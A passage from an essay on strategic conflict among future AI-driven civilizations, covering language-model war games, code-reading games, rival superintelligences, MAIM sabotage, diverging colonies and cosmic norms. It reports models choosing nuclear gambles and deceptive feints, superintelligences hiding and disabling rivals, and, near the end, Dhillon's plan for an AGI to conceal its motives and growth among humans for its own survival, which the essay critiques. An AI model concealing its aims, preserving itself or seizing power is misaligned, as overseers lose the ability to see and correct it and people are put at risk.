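There is less evidence about attitudes to risk. Prospect theory holds that people tend to be cautious when they stand to gain and more willing to gamble when they face a loss. A 2025 paper by Payne, cited in his crisis study, reports the same pattern in language models. GPT-5.2's late nuclear gambles seem to fit it. However, a risk-neutral player would also gamble if a narrow defeat were no better than a total one, as in the scenario that gave the whole prize to one side. Developers can also change a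 model's attitude to risk, as the experiments with training on small bets showed, so any measurement applies only to the version tested.

### Games between readable programs

In program equilibrium, machines cooperate after reading each other's code, which requires them to understand it. Programs in a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament received their opponents' code, but according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

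Language models are much better at this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 percent after they scrambled every name in the code.

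Suppose one neighbour in ten is hostile, and a civilization correctly identifies 88 percent of hostile neighbours and 88 percent of peaceful ones. A neighbour it judges peaceful would have about a 1.5 percent chance of being hostile, well below the 7 percent at which striking becomes worthwhile in the first section's example. If it struck every neighbour it judged hostile, it would spare 88 percent of its peaceful neighbours, but about 55 percent of those it struck would be peaceful.

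In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other in ten stages. Before writing a new program, each copy could read its opponent's previous one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximize their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. Only the last group wrote programs with feints, so the instructions again shaped the strategies. But deception brought these agents little benefit against opponents who could study their code, and they did not score much better than those opponents.

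*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses proofs instead of predictions. For every pair of programs in its library, it includes a Lean proof of what happens between them, written either by hand or by an AI agent built on Claude. Current AI can therefore help prove how two short programs will treat each other, which is part of what DiGiovanni and Clifton's agreements require.

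These programs are far simpler than the models that write them, and no model in these experiments had to examine another entire model. The players also didn't have to prove that the code they showed was the code they would run, because the researchers ran it for them. Two civilizations 100 light years apart have no third party to do this.

### What carries over to machines that design their successors

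The attack rates probably don't carry over to machine civilizations. They vary too much with the model, the wording and the language to describe machines in general, and a civilization that has redesigned its minds many times could have removed the habits its first models learned from their makers' writing. But it might also have kept them, because a machine that protects its goals would protect even those it acquired by accident. If an early model truly valued restraint, it would try to pass that value on to its successors, and a quirk of early training could last for millions of years.

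The effects of the situation are more likely to carry over to machine civilizations. The four models Chupilkin tested attacked at very different rates, but all went to war when they knew the game would end. The incentive behind that result does not depend on what the players are made of. However, the models had probably learned game theory from human texts, so their behaviour is not independent proof that the theory is right. They also had nothing real to lose, whereas a civilization facing extinction might think longer and check its conclusions more carefully.

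Inconsistent decisions would be especially dangerous for a civilization with many copies. If each of a hundred sites could launch a first strike by itself, and each had a 1 percent chance of wrongly doing so in a crisis, the chance of at least one launch would be 63 percent. If a launch instead required three votes from a single panel of five copies, the chance of a mistaken strike would fall to about one in 100,000. This protection works only if the copies err independently. Five copies of GPT-5.2 voting in Touchent's game would almost always have agreed to launch.

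## Relations among future AI-driven civilizations

Rival superintelligences could arise on Earth within a few months or years of each other. Colonies that leave the solar system could grow apart from it and from one another. Much later, their descendants could meet an expanding civilization that began somewhere else. The strike comparison applies in all three settings, but its terms differ greatly in size, mainly for the reasons in this table.

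| | Rivals on Earth | Colonies with a common origin | Civilizations meeting at a frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | At most 20,000 km | From nearby planets to tens of light years or more | Origins about a billion light years apart, borders touching |
| Delay for a question and answer | About a fifth of a second | Minutes to centuries | Short at the border, hundreds of millions of years if home must reply |
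| Dispersal | Data centres on one planet | Few sites at first, many later | Up to tens of millions of galaxies each |
| Shared history | Same makers, languages and chips | Everything up to departure | None |
| Means of verification | Inspectors, spies, reading each other's code | Inspection before departure, resident inspectors afterwards | Long observation, exchange of minds at the border |
| Third parties | Governments, companies and other AIs, all close by | Other colonies, years or decades away | Other expanding civilizations, usually very far away |

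Liu's dark forest combines the worst features of the three cases. Its civilizations are strangers to each other, like those that meet at a frontier. They are as easy to destroy as rivals on one planet, and communication between them is slow, as it is between colonies.

### Rival superintelligences on one planet

In *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025), a post on the blog Continuations, the investor Albert Wenger applies Liu's idea to artificial superintelligences, or ASIs, on Earth. He argues against a Manhattan Project to build one before anybody else does. Nuclear deterrence began only after spies leaked the secrets of the bomb and a second country had it. Several ASIs might restrain each other in the same way, since any that tried to dominate would expect the others to destroy it. Wenger thinks they would also stay hidden, each gathering enough resources to pursue its goals but not enough to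 attract attention.

These two ideas are in tension, because a rival has to be known, or at least suspected, to deter anyone. Suspicion might be enough. If an ASI sees a 20 percent chance that a hidden rival would notice its bid for power, and a 50 percent chance that this rival would then destroy it, the bid carries a 10 percent risk of destruction from hidden rivals alone.

Staying hidden would be difficult, though, because an ASI runs on chips and electricity that somebody owns and meters. It could store dormant copies of itself fairly easily, but they could do nothing until they had hardware to run on.

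Several of the conditions behind Liu's conclusion do not hold on Earth. AIs that learned from the same human writing share a language. They can answer each other almost at once, so each can respond to a small breach of an agreement before it grows. Inspectors can visit the building where a program runs, and governments can enforce a treaty.

Other conditions of the dark forest argument become stronger. An AI that improves itself could overtake its rivals in weeks, which makes a technological explosion a more immediate danger than it is between stars. A cyberattack reaches its target in a fraction of a second and takes few resources. Each rival's data centres are within reach of the others' weapons, and the rivals compete for the same chips and power stations.

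The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model what happens when the first AI capable of disabling all others meets the next one to arrive. The first AI wins outright if

time to attack < lag + time to defend

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3, the second AI survives as long as it is less than 27 days behind. If an attack takes only 6 days, a lag of more than 3 is fatal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be quicker than defences, because an attacker needs only one software flaw that the defender has missed. Heavy spending on security could reverse this by finding nearly all the flaws.

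They think several surviving superintelligences would probably be safer for humanity than one. If each AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single survivor will probably not share them, but a large population would include some that do. The advantage could disappear if the AIs fought constantly and people died as bystanders.

The model assumes that a successful attack leaves nobody able to retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why this matters by comparing an AI race with a nuclear standoff. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

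(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is what the attack itself takes. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize must be worth about 12 when π is 90 percent, and 910 when it is 10 percent. A reliable second strike therefore makes waiting safe. In an AI race, the paper argues, the loser has no second strike. The winner will dominate it if the winner controls its AI, and they will both face ruin if the winner doesn't.

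In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) try to restore deterrence by moving the threat to an earlier stage. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to disable any rival project that seems close to giving its owner control over everyone else. They describe escalating responses, from espionage to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data, then open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Because sabotage is relatively easy, they believe the major powers are already in this situation.

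A state could try to protect its AI project by building the data centre underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long, and that the project could cost several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff, and rivals could threaten something else the state valued.

MAIM relies on attacks that leave the victim fully able to hit back, so *s* is zero, but with little reason to hit back hard. Suppose a state expects to lose 0.10 of its future if it leaves a rival's project alone. If it would lose 0.02 to retaliation for covert sabotage, and the other terms keep their values from the first section, the right side of the strike comparison is 0.041. That is less than 0.10, so sabotage is worthwhile. If it would lose 0.20 to retaliation for a missile strike, the right side is 0.221 and the strike is a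 mistake.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) bases an objection on the gap between those two results. AI may make projects much harder to spy on and sabotage. MAIM would then depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. In the example, the rival would have good reason to think the state was bluffing. A more frightened state, with *h* at 0.30, would not be bluffing, and a rival that mistakenly thought it was could start a war.

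MAIM also reverses the usual advice to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even a rumour of a fortified data centre could alarm other states, and they want large AI projects to be open to inspection and far from cities. They suggest that AI inspectors could examine a project's code on site and report only whether it was breaking the rules. This resembles the conditional disclosure described in the section on stable values, except that on Earth the inspectors can also check the machines. States are more likely to attack a project they cannot see than one they can inspect, at least while they can still tell a dangerous project from a harmless one.

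However, MAIM is a plan for states that still control their AIs, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. If superintelligences began acting for themselves, whether more than one survived would depend on the balance between attack, lag and defence.

### Colonies that grow apart

A civilization that spreads to other stars is much harder to destroy, but some of its colonies may become its enemies. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in his 2020 book *Dark Skies* that settling space threatens human survival. According to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, the main danger is that people who can steer asteroids can also use them as weapons. Deudney wants humanity to stay on Earth for at least a few centuries. He also warns that Earth could not stop a distant colony from building an unfriendly AI, but according to the summary,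 he says little else about AI or digital people.

The philosopher Torres makes a related argument in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018). Settlers on different worlds would evolve, redesign their bodies and minds, and develop their own languages and ideologies, until they could no longer understand each other's intentions. Each would arm for defence and see the others' defences as possible preparations for attack. A government with police and courts can end such a spiral on Earth, but police travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach a planet 20 light years away, far too late to intervene.

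Torres argues that deterrence would also fail because, with billions of species nearby, a victim couldn't tell who had attacked it. In the strike comparison, if survivors could identify their attacker only 30 percent of the time, *r* would fall from 0.5 to 0.15. With the first section's other values, a strike would become worthwhile when *h* was above 3.6 percent instead of about 7 percent.

Torres was thinking mainly of biological and partly mechanical descendants, and machines could avoid some of this divergence by copying themselves accurately. But they could also change themselves on purpose, much faster than evolution could. The problem grows with the number of colonies, as it does with time. If each of a thousand colonies has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of turning hostile, the chance that at least one does so within 10,000 years is 63 percent.

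Civilizations can diverge in power faster than in values. If a young colony's industry doubles every year, a neighbour 20 light years away sees the colony as it was 20 years ago, with about a millionth of its current industry. But the neighbour knows what the colony started with and can estimate how fast it might be growing, which the hunter in Liu's dark forest could not do with a stranger.

According to *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), Torres concluded that any delay in colonizing space is "immensely desirable". Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that this picture is largely flawed, and that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. Delay also prolongs the vulnerable period before a civilization has spread. Keeping everyone on Earth would require the power to stop every group that wanted to leave. The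 summary of *Dark Skies* says Deudney doesn't sufficiently address this problem.

### What could hold colonies together

The founders of a machine civilization could try to prevent such wars by locking in the values of every colony before the first ship left, using the error correction described earlier. This would prevent drift but also preserve the founders' mistakes. If their values have a 10 percent chance of containing an error that would waste half of the future, locking them in has an expected loss of 5 percent of the future. That is worthwhile only if it prevents a larger expected loss from war.

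The founders could lock in much less, perhaps only a rule against striking first. The colonies could then change their art, politics and ambitions. But the rule would have to define an attack well enough to cover weapons not yet invented, and a colony would have to obey it even when it had strong evidence that a neighbour was preparing for war.

Colonies could also all use the same design of mind. They could then understand each other easily and check whether a neighbour still matched the original, but they would also know each other's weaknesses. The earlier case for striking required an attacker to be at least 84 percent sure that it had an exploit that worked on every copy, which seemed implausible against alien software. A colony that runs the same software as its target might be 90 percent sure, and with the first section's values it should then strike a neighbour it considers dangerous.

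*Dark Skies* (2023), a review of Deudney's book on the blog Bayesian Investor, discusses his warning that once species have diverged, one could use a lethal disease against another without endangering itself. The reviewer answers that smallpox devastated the Americas even though its carriers and victims were the same species. Machines that share a design may have even less protection, because an attacker could fix a shared flaw in its own copies before exploiting it in everyone else's.

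Keeping designs identical would also slow progress. If every colony had to approve each change, a network 100 light years across could make only about five successive changes in a thousand years.

Colonies could also sign an agreement before departure and take its enforcers with them. A machine government could put a copy of itself in every system, whereas Torres assumes that police have to come from a central government. Each copy could inspect local factories and stop anyone from building certain weapons, without waiting for orders. The colonies would give up the most freedom under this arrangement, because a guard that its own colony could switch off would not reassure the others. Amending a flawed treaty could take centuries, and identical guards would share any weakness.

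None of these measures would bind a group that left without them. The group's former neighbours would know roughly when it left and what it took, but over time they would have to treat it more like a stranger.

### Meetings at a frontier

Hanson and colleagues' model of loud, or "grabby", aliens roughly estimates when civilizations of separate origin would meet. It implies about one such civilization per million galaxies, or roughly 800 million light years between their origins at the present density of galaxies. *The Search for Technosignatures* reports a similar figure, on the order of a billion light years, from earlier models. In one of Hanson and colleagues' scenarios, civilizations expand at half the speed of light. Half of them first meet another between about 0.5 and 2.2 billion years after they begin to expand, and 1 percent do so within 19 million years.

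By then each civilization might hold between a hundred thousand and thirty million galaxies. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether these civilizations would fight or keep peaceful borders.

Civilizations that had visibly changed so much of the sky could no longer hide. Suppose two of them start at the same time, 800 million light years apart, and each expands at half the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, they meet after 800 million years, but ships at the frontier see the other civilization about 270 million years earlier. At 90 percent of the speed of light, the warning shrinks to about 23 million years. If most expansion is quiet, as Ivliev suggests, the two could meet with no warning.

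Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, worked out where the border between two expanding civilizations would be if they neither fought nor shared, and whoever reached a galaxy first kept it. Self-copying machines can fill a galaxy in less time than they need to reach the next one, so the border would be thin, with both sides present in very few galaxies.

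Under this rule, latecomers get much less space. Suppose a young civilization is about to expand when it sees another at an early stage, 3 billion light years away. The other has been growing for a very long time since that light left it. If both expand at 60 percent of the speed of light, Olson's formula gives the latecomer about 27 percent of the volume it would have had alone. At 90 percent, it gets about 6 percent. Higher speeds help the latecomer only up to about three quarters of the speed of light, after which the other side's head start outweighs the benefit. If the latecomer sees two older civilizations, it may be trapped, with a border in every direction.

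A latecomer may resent such a border, but it has little reason to fear extinction. If each side holds a million galaxies and could lose at most a strip of 10,000 along the border, only 1 percent of its territory is at risk. With a 10 percent chance that the neighbour will seize the strip, *h* is only 0.001. A first strike could not eliminate the neighbour. If it gave the survivors an even chance of seizing the strip, the expected loss from retaliation alone would be 0.005, which is greater than *h*, so striking would be a mistake.

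The border should also become more stable over time. Both sides are probably technologically mature by the time they meet, and they can no longer grow once other civilizations surround them, so the main causes of preventive war disappear.

The calculation changes if a weapon can spread beyond the border. A universal software exploit or a self-copying hunter might cross a million galaxies, but this would take hundreds of millions of years, and news of it could travel slightly faster. Hanson and colleagues mention a more extreme possibility, in which a civilization triggers vacuum decay and destroys the universe at the speed of light. If physics allows that, nobody could defend against it or detect it before it arrived.

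Neither civilization could act as a single decision-maker, because home would be hundreds of millions of light years from the border. Local machines would decide whether to fight, and any one of the 10,000 border galaxies could start a war. A civilization that hadn't solved the problem of its own diverging colonies could not reliably promise peace to anyone else.

### Norms among cosmic powers

Civilizations that have never met might still follow common rules. Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more powerful beings whose preferences and agreements prevail on the largest scale. The host might include superintelligences, civilizations that span galaxies, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. The likelihood of a host depends partly on the size of the universe, since an infinite universe would contain infinitely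 many advanced civilizations.

Bostrom suggests several ways the host's members could come to share norms. Advanced minds might converge on similar values. Members that were in contact could develop rules as countries do. Members that could never communicate might still predict each other's choices and adjust their own to match, as the readable programs in earlier sections did. Even two enemies might both want an arbitrator strong enough to end their war.

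The possibility of such norms could affect a decision to strike. Suppose a civilization sees a 10 percent chance that powerful observers enforce a rule against first strikes, and expects to lose half its future if they punish it. Then *x* is 0.05 instead of 0.02, which is enough to make striking a mistake in the first section's example.

It is much harder to say what the norms would be. Bostrom lists several ways of sharing influence, such as one vote per civilization, one vote per unit of energy, or extra votes for those who came first. The last would appeal to old civilizations but not to young ones. A norm could even require its followers to attack certain newcomers. Dam's theorem applies here too, because an unseen power might punish restraint as easily as aggression. The best reason to expect a rule against first strikes is that nearly every civilization would like others to follow it,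 although one that is sure of its strength might not want to follow it itself.

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the idea relies on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AIs want, whether aliens expand, and whether different kinds of mind converge. Bostrom's practical advice depends somewhat less on these assumptions. He thinks humanity should build a superintelligence that cooperates readily and is satisfied with limited resources. Such a machine would be a better neighbour whether or not a host exists, provided it could still defend itself.

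### Advice for Earth

Some authors have drawn advice for today from these distant possibilities. Naudé recommends developing AI faster as a precaution, because humanity may need an AGI to detect alien machines and protect itself from them. Without one, it may eventually become extinct anyway. Naudé also wants economic growth to continue until humanity can build an AGI and expand into the galaxy, and argues that a stagnant economy would bring more conflict because one person's gain would be another's loss.

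Naudé's argument is a reason to build a safe AGI eventually, but it gives almost no reason to hurry. Naudé cites an estimate that we will meet an expanding civilization in around 500 million years. If the meeting is equally likely to happen in any year before then, delaying AGI by a century adds about one in five million to the chance of being caught unprepared. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of a fatal accident with our own AI by even one in a million. A hidden enemy could be much closer, but even a one-in-a-million chance of attack each year is only about one in 10,000 over a century.

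Haste could also increase the danger. Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage a country that took the lead, and Liu's hunter fears a sudden jump in another civilization's abilities. Naudé advises humanity to keep radio silence and avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilization, which would be difficult while expanding into the galaxy.

In *A Silent Universe and the Future of AGI*, Dhillon (2025) advises an AGI to hide among humans. Dhillon assumes that older intelligences may be watching for rivals. They would see biological creatures as slow to spread and therefore not very threatening, but might destroy a machine that had visibly broken away from its makers. Under Dhillon's Strategic Co-evolution Protection Envelope (SCOPE), the AGI would keep its energy use within the range expected of humans, expand only through human projects such as a lunar base, and discourage sudden social change.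 It would lose its disguise if humanity collapsed, so it would have a selfish reason to keep people safe.

Dhillon admits that under the plan, the AGI would treat people as a means to its own survival, hide its motives from them and limit their freedom to choose their own future. The plan could also make Earth more dangerous. Under MAIM, rival states would most fear an AI that conceals its growth inside ordinary human projects, and they might sabotage harmless projects while searching for it.

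Keeping humans as a disguise might not fool an old civilization, which would probably know that biological species tend to build AIs and might strike before an AI could. If that civilization judged Earth only by distant signals, an AGI could imitate human activity without keeping any humans, and SCOPE would then give the AGI no reason to protect them.

The AGI can never prove that nobody is watching, so its caution would never expire, which Dhillon regards as a strength. But the sacrifice that this caution requires would also be permanent. An AGI should give up half of its potential output to look human only if the disguise prevents an expected loss of more than half of its future. The mere possibility of watchers can't establish that, especially since some might be more alarmed by a machine that hides than by one that introduces itself.
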